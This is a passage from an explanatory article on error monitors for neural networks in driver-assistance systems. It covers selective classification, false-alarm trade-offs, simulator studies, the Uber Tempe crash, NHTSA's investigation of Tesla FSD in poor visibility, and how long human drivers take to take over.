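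Further rejections also remove fewer and fewer errors. The first 500 rejections in the table remove 300 errors, while the last 3,000 remove 35. In 1970, Chow proved that the error rate under his rule can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. At a threshold of 99%, the next 100 outputs to be rejected would contain about one error. This holds only if the probabilities are exact.

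A lenient threshold may achieve very little. On CIFAR-10, Weiss and Tonella also tested thresholds set to wrongly reject only about 1% of the correctly classified validation images. The monitor then kept at least 97% of the ordinary test images, but accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points, compared with seven or eight at the 10% setting described earlier.

### The gap to a perfect monitor

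A perfect monitor would reject only wrong outputs. In the invented case it would reject exactly 500 and keep 9,500, all of them right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this ideal as a benchmark. If the network alone has accuracy a, the best possible accuracy among kept outputs at coverage c is

- 100% if c is at most a
- a/c if c is greater than a, because the system then has to keep some errors

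They call the difference between this limit and the accuracy a real monitor achieves the selective classification gap. In the invented case, the limit at 90% coverage is 100% and the monitor reaches 98.9%, so the gap is 1.1 percentage points. At 95% coverage, the gap is 2.1 points.

They trace the gap to five sources:

- **Noise in the data.** Because of data uncertainty, even the best possible classifier would get some inputs wrong.
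- **A limited network.** The network may be too simple to learn the best available answer.
- **Ranking errors.** The monitor's score puts some outputs that are likely to be wrong above others that are likely to be right.
- **Too few test images.** The engineer estimates the threshold and the error rate from a finite sample, so both are slightly off.
- **Imperfect training and changed conditions.** The training process may stop short of the best weights, and the images in use may differ from those in training.

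The ranking error is the accuracy lost when the monitor keeps outputs that are less likely to be right than some it rejects. Suppose someone who knew each output's true probability of being right kept the 9,000 with the highest probabilities, and 45 of those were wrong. The monitor's 9,000 contain 100 errors, so poor ranking accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.1 percentage points. No monitor could eliminate the other 0.5 points at this coverage without a better network or clearer images.

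Sampling error can also matter. If an engineer sets a threshold for 90% coverage using 1,000 validation images, the actual coverage will typically be off by about one percentage point. With 100 images, it will typically be off by about three.

Rabanser and Papernot combine the five sources in a formula that is meant to give an upper limit on the gap. They acknowledge that the sources interact, since a bigger network often ranks its outputs better too. The formula is also flawed because its term for the limits of the network can reach its maximum for an unambiguous image that the network labels correctly. The list of sources is therefore more useful for finding the causes of the gap than for calculating how much each one contributes.

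The experiments support the list. Rabanser and Papernot compared a small convolutional network with two larger ones, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50, on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models. The larger networks came closer to the ideal curve. To study noise, they used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that several people had relabelled, and found larger gaps from the ideal curve for images on which those people disagreed more. They also saw both effects in artificial data, where they could set the amount of noise.

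Larger networks do better partly because they make fewer errors, which leaves less for the monitor to get wrong. If a monitor rejects outputs at random, its gap averaged over all coverage levels is −a × ln(a), where a is the network's accuracy. This gap is about 22 points for a network with 75% accuracy and 5 points for one with 95%.

### Why recalibration hardly helps

Recalibrating an overconfident network makes it easier to set a threshold by weighing the harm of errors against the burden of human review. But many recalibration methods change the scores without changing their order. For example, if recalibration changes scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, a monitor that keeps the two highest-scoring outputs still keeps the same two. The error rate at any given coverage therefore stays the same, and so does the gap.

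Temperature scaling is a slight exception. It never changes the order of the classes for one image, but with three or more classes it can change which of two images gets the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with these raw scores.

| Image | Raw scores | Confidence with T = 1 | Confidence with T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 57.6% | 41.1% |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 51.2% | 42.8% |

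Image A has two equally weak competing classes, and image B has one strong competitor and one very weak one. A higher temperature strengthens weak competitors most, so A's confidence falls more than B's and ends up lower. Such swaps require a particular combination of scores, and Rabanser and Papernot expect them to have little effect overall.

They tested this on CIFAR-100 with four methods: the highest softmax value, temperature scaling, an ensemble of five networks, and self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of doubtful examples during training. They averaged the results over five training runs. Rabanser (2025) gives the figures in his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. The gap is averaged over all coverage levels, and all values are in percentage points.

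| Method | Small network, gap | Small network, ECE | ResNet-18, gap | ResNet-18, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 8.6 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Self-adaptive training | 8.1 | 11.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Ensemble of five | 6.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but reduced the gap by only 0.1 points. The ensemble was slightly worse calibrated, yet it reduced the gap by 2.1 points because averaging several answers changes which outputs the monitor accepts. For WideResNet-50, temperature scaling increased the gap from 3.1 to 3.2 points, while the ensemble reduced it to 2.6.

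Some recalibration methods can even make a monitor worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores within a range with a single value, so the monitor can no longer rank the outputs in that range and must choose among them at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for this purpose.

An engineer can check whether better ranking is possible by training a small second model to predict the network's errors from its internal features. If the second model predicts them better than the network's own confidence does, the confidence is missing information that a better monitor could use. On CIFAR-10, a second model added almost nothing to ResNet-18's confidence. On CIFAR-100, it helped considerably with ordinary or temperature-scaled confidence, but hardly at all with self-adaptive training or an ensemble. On the car photographs, it helped with every method except the ensemble.

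### Thousands of decisions an hour

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny on test images can be intolerable on the road. A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them and each flag triggers its own takeover request, the driver gets 36 false alarms an hour. For the driver to get only one every 100 hours, the monitor could wrongly flag at most one frame in 3.6 million.

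Chow's rule does not directly cover this situation because it treats each output as a separate decision with fixed penalties. An error in a single frame is usually harmless, since tracking software bridges short gaps. A driver who gets dozens of false alarms an hour may stop taking them seriously, making each handover less reliable. It makes more sense to apply the rule to a whole event, such as an approaching obstacle, than to each frame.

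The system can avoid some false alarms by requiring several flagged frames in a row before it raises an alarm. If false flags were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a shadow that triggers a false flag in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. The table compares independent flags with an invented case in which a falsely flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so false flags come in runs that average 10 frames. The distances are for a car at 108 km/h.

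| Flagged frames required | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, in runs | Shortest delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 3.6 | none | 0 m |
| 3 | 0.00004 | 2.9 | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| 10 | practically 0 | 1.4 | 0.9 s | 27 m |
| 57 | practically 0 | 0.01 | 5.6 s | 168 m |

When flags come in runs, treating each run as one alarm reduces 36 alarms an hour to 3.6, and requiring three flagged frames in a row reduces them only slightly further. Reducing false alarms to one in 100 hours requires 57 flagged frames in a row, during which the car travels 168 metres. If the network makes one dangerous error in 100 hours and the three-frame rule catches it, 290 of the 291 alarms in that time are false.

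The actual delay is often longer than the table shows, because a monitor doesn't flag every frame of a real error. If it flags each frame with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the first flag comes after 1.25 frames on average and the third in a row after 4.8. With a probability of 50%, the averages are 2 and 14 frames, so waiting for three flags in a row delays the alarm by 1.2 seconds, or 36 metres. A weak monitor therefore causes more false alarms and also loses more time when an engineer tries to suppress them. A rule such as "three of the last five frames" allows for missed frames and responds sooner, but it lets more false alarms through.

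Using successive frames can also save computing time. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) proposes running a different member of an ensemble on each consecutive frame, much as Vogt and colleagues do with dropout runs. At 10 frames a second, the last of five networks gives its answer 0.4 seconds after the first, so it takes that long for all five to process an object that has just appeared.

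### What a statistical guarantee covers

The selective risk measured on test images is only an estimate. An engineer may want a firmer statement, such as "with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of the kept outputs are wrong". Geifman and El-Yaniv published a method for this in 2017 that works with an already trained network. The basic idea is as follows:

1. The engineer collects labelled images that the network did not see in training.
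2. For a given threshold, the engineer counts the kept outputs and the errors among them.
3. A standard statistical formula turns these counts into an upper limit on the true error rate.
4. The engineer looks for the threshold that keeps the most outputs while holding this limit below the target. The formula has to allow for the number of thresholds tried, since one of them could look good by chance.

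In the invented case, with 100 errors among 9,000 kept outputs, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.3% for a threshold fixed in advance. Strict targets take many images to verify. Even with no errors, the engineer needs 299 kept outputs to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million.

Conformal methods offer a related guarantee. In their basic form, they produce a set of labels for each input, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", and guarantee that the set contains the correct label in at least, say, 95% of cases. The system can hand over whenever the set does not contain exactly one label. However, more than 5% of the single labels can still be wrong. If 50 of 100 sets contain one label and all five misses are among them, 10% of the single labels are wrong. Other conformal methods directly limit a chosen loss,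 averaged over many inputs.

These guarantees hold for any network design, even when the confidence score is poor. With a poor score, the system has to reject more outputs to meet the target, perhaps nearly all of them. But the guarantees depend on the labelled images representing those the system will process later. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method also requires the images to be independent of each other, which video frames are not. At 10 frames a second, 9,000 frames cover only 15 minutes of driving, possibly on one road in one kind of weather.

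The guarantee applies only to the mix of conditions in the labelled data, so it no longer holds when that mix changes. Suppose the selective risk is 1% in clear weather and 10% in fog, and 5% of the kept outputs in the labelled data come from fog. The average is then 1.45%, and a guarantee of 2% could be valid. In a month when half of the kept outputs come from fog, the selective risk is 5.5%. Even if conditions stay the same, a limit on the average would not protect a driver who mostly drives in fog, or pedestrians if the errors are concentrated on them. Rabanser and Papernot therefore recommend reporting results separately for different groups of people.

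Their experiments suggest that changed conditions also make the monitor worse. They tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with increasing levels of damage, and on tissue images from a hospital not represented in the training data. The gap grew as the damage became more severe and was larger for the new hospital, so the monitor separated right from wrong outputs less well just when the network was making more errors. They recommend combining abstention with a check for changed conditions. An engineer can also give more weight to labelled images that resemble the new conditions, but this works only if the labelled data includes enough of them. Without labelled images of fog, for example, an engineer can't use weighting to estimate how often the network is wrong in fog.

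## Do monitors warn early enough on the road?

Researchers mostly test monitors on collections of separate images, checking only whether the monitor flags the network's errors. On the road, it also has to flag them in time. An alarm one frame before impact would count as a success in an image test but be useless to the driver. Simulator tests measure how early monitors warn, and two US investigations of real crashes show how an alert can come too late.

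### How an error becomes a crash

In a moving car, the network's output affects what the camera sees next, unlike in a test on a fixed set of images. If the network steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from an unusual angle, which makes another mistake more likely, and the car may drift further.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how bad this can get for a system that learns by copying a human. Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability ε in each frame as long as it is still on the human's course, and in the worst case never recovers after its first mistake. Over T frames, the expected number of wrong frames is then at most

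ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.1%, the worst case over 100 frames (10 seconds at 10 frames a second) is about 5 wrong frames. If mistakes didn't affect later frames, the expected number would be 0.1. A car that corrects small deviations will do much better than the worst case, but a test on separate images can't show whether a car corrects them.

Such a test can also make errors look worse than they are. A falsely detected object beside the road may not affect the car's path, and tracking software bridges short gaps in detection. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the detector missed an object in one frame would correctly flag errors, but it would mostly interrupt drivers who were in no danger.

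Lead time is the time between an alarm and the crash it warns of. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver needs two seconds to start braking (real drivers vary widely) and then slows the car by 6 metres per second every second.

| Lead time | Distance at the alarm | Distance left for braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 m | none | 108 km/h |
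| 2 s | 60 m | none | 108 km/h |
| 3 s | 90 m | 30 m | 84 km/h |
| 4 s | 120 m | 60 m | 48 km/h |
| 4.5 s | 135 m | 75 m | no impact |

The first two seconds of lead time do not reduce the impact. With 4 seconds there is still a serious crash, and with 4.5 seconds there is none.

A detection rate that counts frames doesn't measure how early a monitor warns the driver. Suppose the network is wrong in all 50 frames from the five seconds before the crash. One monitor flags only the first 10 frames, and another flags only the last 40. The second has the higher detection rate, 80% against 20%. But the first warns the driver five seconds ahead, early enough to stop, while the second warns four seconds ahead, and the car hits the obstacle at 48 km/h.

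### Judging a monitor by the errors it prevents

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that tests of monitors should count how many of the network's wrong outputs a monitor discards. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. Many studies instead measure how well a monitor separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, which is not the same as predicting errors.

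In experiments on common image collections, a monitor could be very good at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones and still let through many errors. The monitor that was best at recognising unfamiliar images was not always the best at catching errors, so an engineer who relied on the usual test, which measures only the first skill, could choose the wrong monitor.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs can still make sense. A network trained only in clear weather may happen to label a few foggy images correctly and then get the next one wrong, so a cautious engineer may want the car to hand over as soon as fog appears. This rule is sensible for a system approved only for clear weather. But its benefit also depends on how many errors it prevents and how many unnecessary handovers it causes, so it still needs the test that Guérin and colleagues propose.

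In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), Guérin and colleagues extend the argument from single outputs to the whole system. They propose three measures:

- **Safety gain** is the harm that the monitor prevents.
- **Residual hazard** is the danger that remains with the monitor in place.
- **Availability cost** is the useful work the system loses because the monitor intervenes.

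To calculate these measures, the engineer has to specify how each output affects later harm and benefit. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 simulated drives would end in a crash without a monitor. The monitor raises an alarm before 15 of these crashes, but only 9 of the alarms leave the driver enough time to react. It also interrupts 50 drives that would have ended safely.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
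| Crashes with an alarm beforehand | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Crashes prevented | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Crashes that still happen | 11 |
| Safe drives interrupted | 50 of 980 (5%) |

If two of the 50 unnecessary interruptions led to a crash, for example because the car stopped in a live traffic lane, the monitor would prevent a net seven crashes instead of nine. Measuring this net effect requires complete drives in which the monitor's alarm can change the outcome. Most published tests only check whether an alarm came before the failure, so they measure something closer to the 75% than to the 45%.

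### Predicting failures in a simulator

Engineers cannot let real cars crash hundreds of times to test a monitor, so much of the evidence on lead times comes from simulators. An early and influential example is SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues presented in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). It monitors a network that steers a simulated car using camera images, and works as follows:

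1. An autoencoder learns to compress images from normal driving and reconstruct them. Engineers train it on the same images as the driving network.
2. During a drive, SelfOracle compares each camera image with its reconstruction. For an image with n pixel values x_1 to x_n and reconstructed values y_1 to y_n, the error is ((x_1 − y_1)² + … + (x_n − y_n)²) / n.
3. A large error suggests that the image is unlike the training images. To set the threshold, the engineer fits a probability distribution to the errors from normal driving and chooses a value that they rarely exceed.
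4. SelfOracle also takes the errors from preceding images into account, so that a single odd frame is less likely to trigger an alarm.

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in an open-source simulator from the online school Udacity, using driving networks from earlier research. They modified the simulator to add rain, snow or darkness during a drive. This produced 765 labelled episodes in which the car collided with something or left the road. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, up to six seconds in advance, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a common measure of detection quality, was twice that of DeepRoad, an earlier method for checking input images.

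Six seconds would be enough in the braking example above, but it is the longest lead time, not the typical one. The 1% false-alarm rate can also mean many alarms. If it applied to each second of driving, for example, the driver would get 36 false alarms an hour.

SelfOracle, like other autoencoder monitors, uses no information from inside the network it monitors (*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, 2024). A new billboard beside the road may therefore raise the reconstruction error without affecting the steering.

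ThirdEye, which Stocco, Nunes and colleagues published in 2022, computes an attention map from the driving network, showing which parts of the image most influence the steering, and converts it into a score. One version averages the values in the map, and another uses an autoencoder to check whether the map looks unusual. If the steering suddenly depends on the sky instead of the lane markings, the map changes even though the scene may look ordinary. ThirdEye predicted 98% of the failures in its own tests, up to three seconds in advance. The tests also included driving networks that the researchers had deliberately damaged, so they covered whether a monitor detects faults in the network as well as bad weather.

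The 2024 study compared both monitors with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles in the same simulator. The two uncertainty methods did better, and both warned several seconds in advance. Ensembles detected most failures with no false alarms, even with fairly few networks. Ensembles also did well on separate images, and the simulator results suggest that disagreement between networks can appear early enough to be useful.

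Another approach is to forecast danger directly. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), Sharifi, Stocco and Briand use a second model to predict how a safety measure will change over the next moments, based on the network's outputs and the driving situation. In a car, this measure could be the distance to the edge of the lane. The monitor raises an alarm if the forecast falls below a safe limit, and it is designed to ignore errors that don't threaten the safety measure. However, the forecast depends on the information the model receives. If the network misses a pedestrian and no other source detects them, the forecast distance to the nearest obstacle will look safe.

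All of these tests leave out much of what makes real driving hard. In the Udacity simulator, a car drives around a track without traffic, and the tested networks are small compared with those in current cars. Weather that lasts many seconds also gives a monitor time to react. A car that comes over a hill into low sun may lose its view within a second, and no monitor can warn of glare that has not yet reached the camera. The simulator results show that early warnings are possible, but not how often a monitor would give one in ordinary traffic.

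### Learning from recorded drives

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) used recordings of real driving instead of a simulator. They expected failures to be more common in certain situations, such as complicated junctions or heavy traffic, which a monitor could learn to recognise in advance.

Researchers trained one network to predict a human driver's manoeuvres from camera images, then trained a second to predict how far the first network's predictions would differ from what the human actually did. The second network learned to do this, so the difficulty of a scene for a particular driving network is at least partly predictable. A monitor of this kind could warn the driver when the car approaches a difficult junction, before the driving network makes a mistake there.

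The recordings do not show what would have happened if the network had been in control. A human and the network may take slightly different lines past a parked van, and both may be safe. But a small difference can be dangerous if it persists and takes the car out of its lane. The method therefore predicts disagreement with a human, which is related to danger but does not measure crashes or the time left to prevent them.

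### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US federal accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. She was then about 110 metres away. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, and hard braking would have stopped it in roughly 30 metres.

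The system failed to brake because it kept changing its classification of her and its prediction of where she was going. The table lists the main steps.

| Time before impact | Label | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
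| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the system changed the pedestrian's label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not detect that she had been moving steadily towards the car's lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

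The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, because false alarms could otherwise have caused the car to brake or swerve violently. The audible alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, took hold of the steering wheel only 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators. The late alert was one of several failures, and an attentive operator might have prevented the crash without any alert.

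The changing labels were a warning sign. A simple monitor that raised an alarm at the third change of label could have done so 3.8 seconds before impact at the earliest, when the car was about 75 metres away. That is more than three seconds before the actual alert. But labels also change for distant objects that pose no danger, so the same rule might produce many false alarms. The rule would be more useful if it applied only to objects that could enter the car's path, and if it made the car slow down gently instead of waiting for certainty.

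Uber's one-second delay is an extreme example of the trade-off described in the previous section. The delay reduced false alarms but used up most of the time that remained.

### Tesla's warning system for poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, is investigating the monitor in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is already in millions of cars. Despite the name, FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road at all times. It detects other road users using only cameras.

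Tesla started moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It then introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver. The alleged defect is that the system fails to do this in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

The investigation began in October 2024 over four crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on the consumer website CarComplaints, describes them briefly. A 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023. The other three crashes involved Model 3 cars, with one alleged injury.

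On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it either closes a case or seeks a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal crash and another that caused an injury. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

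NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, where the system either did not detect the problem or left the driver too little time to react. In each of those crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

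A monitor that uses the same cameras as the driving system is vulnerable to the same glare and fog. It can still help if it detects them, even when it can't identify the objects they hide.

### Would Tesla's update have helped?

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA repeats this estimate in the document that closed the first phase of the investigation.

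The wording is cautious. An update could affect a crash by giving an earlier alert without preventing the collision. Even if the update had prevented all three crashes, six of the nine would still have happened. NHTSA was also concerned about the updated version. In March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described a "direct photon-counting" method for processing camera data, which it said eliminates the loss of visibility due to glare. That would reduce the need for an alert in glare, but thick fog or dust may leave little usable information about a hidden vehicle in the image, however the software processes it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and for an assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash.

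### Where the warning time goes

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, it asks how long each step takes when visibility is so poor that the system hands control to the driver:

1. from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
2. from recognition until the system decides whether to stay on
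3. from first detection until the alert
4. from the alert until the system switches off

NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before the handover. These details determine how much of the available time the driver gets. Suppose a fog bank becomes visible eight seconds before a crash with a vehicle hidden inside it. If the system takes four seconds to recognise the fog and another two to issue an alert, the driver has two seconds left. In the braking example above, two seconds would be too short to reduce the speed at impact. If the car started slowing as soon as it recognised the fog, the same alert would leave the driver more time.

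For each crash, NHTSA wants to know the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. These figures would replace the phrase "immediately before the crash" with measured lead times, which the agency's public documents do not yet contain.

The form of the alert matters too. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking at the road may notice a silent yellow message later than a chime, or not at all. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers tend to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but it would need data to show that the new alert works at least as well.

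NHTSA has also asked Tesla for the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the monitor, along with the thresholds used. It asks how Tesla has reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility since April 2023, and whether this made the system miss more real problems. With these numbers, an independent engineer could plot detections against false alarms and check whether Tesla set the threshold too leniently.

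### What the driver knew

The strongest argument against blaming the monitor for the crashes is that the driver of a Level 2 car should be watching the road anyway and can often see fog or glare without the system's help.

Drivers do not see the camera images that FSD relies on, so they may not know when those images become inadequate. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. To examine this, it lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each one exaggerates what the system can do. One is Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this claim has less reason to pay extra attention in a snowstorm.

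Tesla has since begun releasing version 15 of FSD. According to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*, citing the electric-vehicle website Electrek, this version monitors the driver's attention less strictly in its faster driving modes. Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in "critical interventions" but has not disclosed the underlying numbers. Fewer dangerous situations would be a benefit, but if drivers pay less attention, they will depend more on the alerts in those that remain.

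### Radar and the limits of the evidence

The letter also mentions an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting situations that cameras miss. But the document's contents are not public, and its title alone doesn't prove this.

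Musk told Electrek in private messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no such radar existed and ordinary radar made the combined signal noisier. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available. Radar can often detect a vehicle through fog or dust, so it could have given the monitor independent evidence in some of the crashes. Whether it would have prevented those crashes depends on how often the radar would have given false alarms and how the software combined the two sensors.

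The nine crashes show that Tesla's monitor can miss common conditions and that some of its alerts came too late to be useful, but they do not show how often it fails. NHTSA selected only crashes, so drives in which a timely alert prevented one are missing. There may also have been more than nine such crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for similar cases. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many times poor visibility impaired FSD, including the times when no crash followed.

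The trade publication TTNews reported that Tesla did not immediately respond when Bloomberg News asked for comment on the upgraded investigation in March. Tesla had until 12 August to answer most of the requests in NHTSA's letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gives Tesla until 23 September to answer the other eight. These include requests for the times between alert and impact, the alert thresholds and the changes meant to reduce false alarms. The investigation remains open, and NHTSA has not decided whether the system has a safety defect.

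## Can a human driver take over in time?

A takeover request prevents a crash only if the driver brakes or steers well enough before the car reaches the hazard. In most experiments, the average driver makes a first move within about four seconds. However, the slowest drivers take more than 15 seconds, and a quick first move does not show that the driver has understood the situation. If the monitor misses an error, it sends no request, and the driver has to notice the danger alone.

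### From the signal to the brake pedal

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone in a Level 3 car when the system detects a stationary van ahead and requests a takeover. The driver has to complete five steps, some of which can overlap.

| Step | In this example | What the car can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Hears the chime | Head or eye movement |
| Look at the road | Looks up from the phone | Direction of gaze |
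| Understand the situation | Realises that the van is not moving and that another car is approaching in the next lane | Nothing directly |
| Choose an action | Decides to brake instead of changing lanes | Nothing directly |
| Act | Puts down the phone, moves hands and feet into position, and brakes | Steering wheel and pedals |

A driver can grab the wheel by reflex before finishing the two steps in the middle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Others count it as complete at the first conscious input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition, partly because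 the time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position hardly varies between situations, which suggests a reflex.

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports an average reaction time of 3.12 seconds for 30 drivers in a simulator. Reaction time did not depend significantly on visibility, the gap to the car in front or that car's acceleration. But the gap and the acceleration did affect how long drivers needed to regain control after reacting, so measuring only reaction time would have missed their effect.

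Even a driver who is looking at the hazard may not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested 76 drivers on a test track. After a long drive with very reliable automation, the car approached an obstacle it would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. Attention reminders and instructions to keep hands on the wheel did not prevent these crashes. The drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle and so did not realise they had to act.

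### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each time ran from the request to take over, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the request started a 60-second countdown.

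They compared conditions within the same study to find out what makes drivers slower or faster. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hands | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
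| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual one only* | −1.41 s |

Drivers take longer when they have more time, so a long takeover time does not always mean a driver is slow. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with 30 seconds to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. Under time pressure, drivers in some of the studies responded quickly but then braked or steered dangerously hard.

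Handheld devices slow takeovers because moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing the request and thinking about it. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against using them wherever an urgent takeover is possible. They found no clear effect of age on takeover time.

The evidence on fatigue is limited. Many of the studies did not record how drowsy their participants were, so the meta-analysis could include closed eyes but not drowsiness. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can also come from long, monotonous monitoring. A driver can be too fatigued to follow the traffic without being close to falling asleep.

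Average takeover times also hide the drivers who are most likely to crash. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, a study of Level 3 takeovers, reports a mean of 3.98 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.85 seconds, but the slowest takeover took 16.30 seconds. If takeover times followed a bell curve, one more than six standard deviations above the mean would almost never occur. The real distribution has a long tail of slow responses, and it may leave out drivers who never respond, because they have no takeover time.

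### Drivers who choose their own moment

Most of these experiments involve an urgent hazard, but many handovers will be routine, such as leaving a motorway. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator without time pressure. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until it prompted them to take over. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. At the simulated speed of 70 mph (113 km/h), the car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. Reading made the drivers slower and their times more variable.

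The slowest driver might have reacted much faster in an emergency, since drivers were told to take over only when it felt safe. The result is still relevant to a car that asks the driver to take over seven seconds before a motorway exit. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that so little notice could make drivers swerve or brake harshly. That may be acceptable to avoid a crash, but in a routine handover it creates a new danger.

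*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared the simulator with a real motorway, where 12 other drivers used a Tesla Model S with Autopilot.

| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
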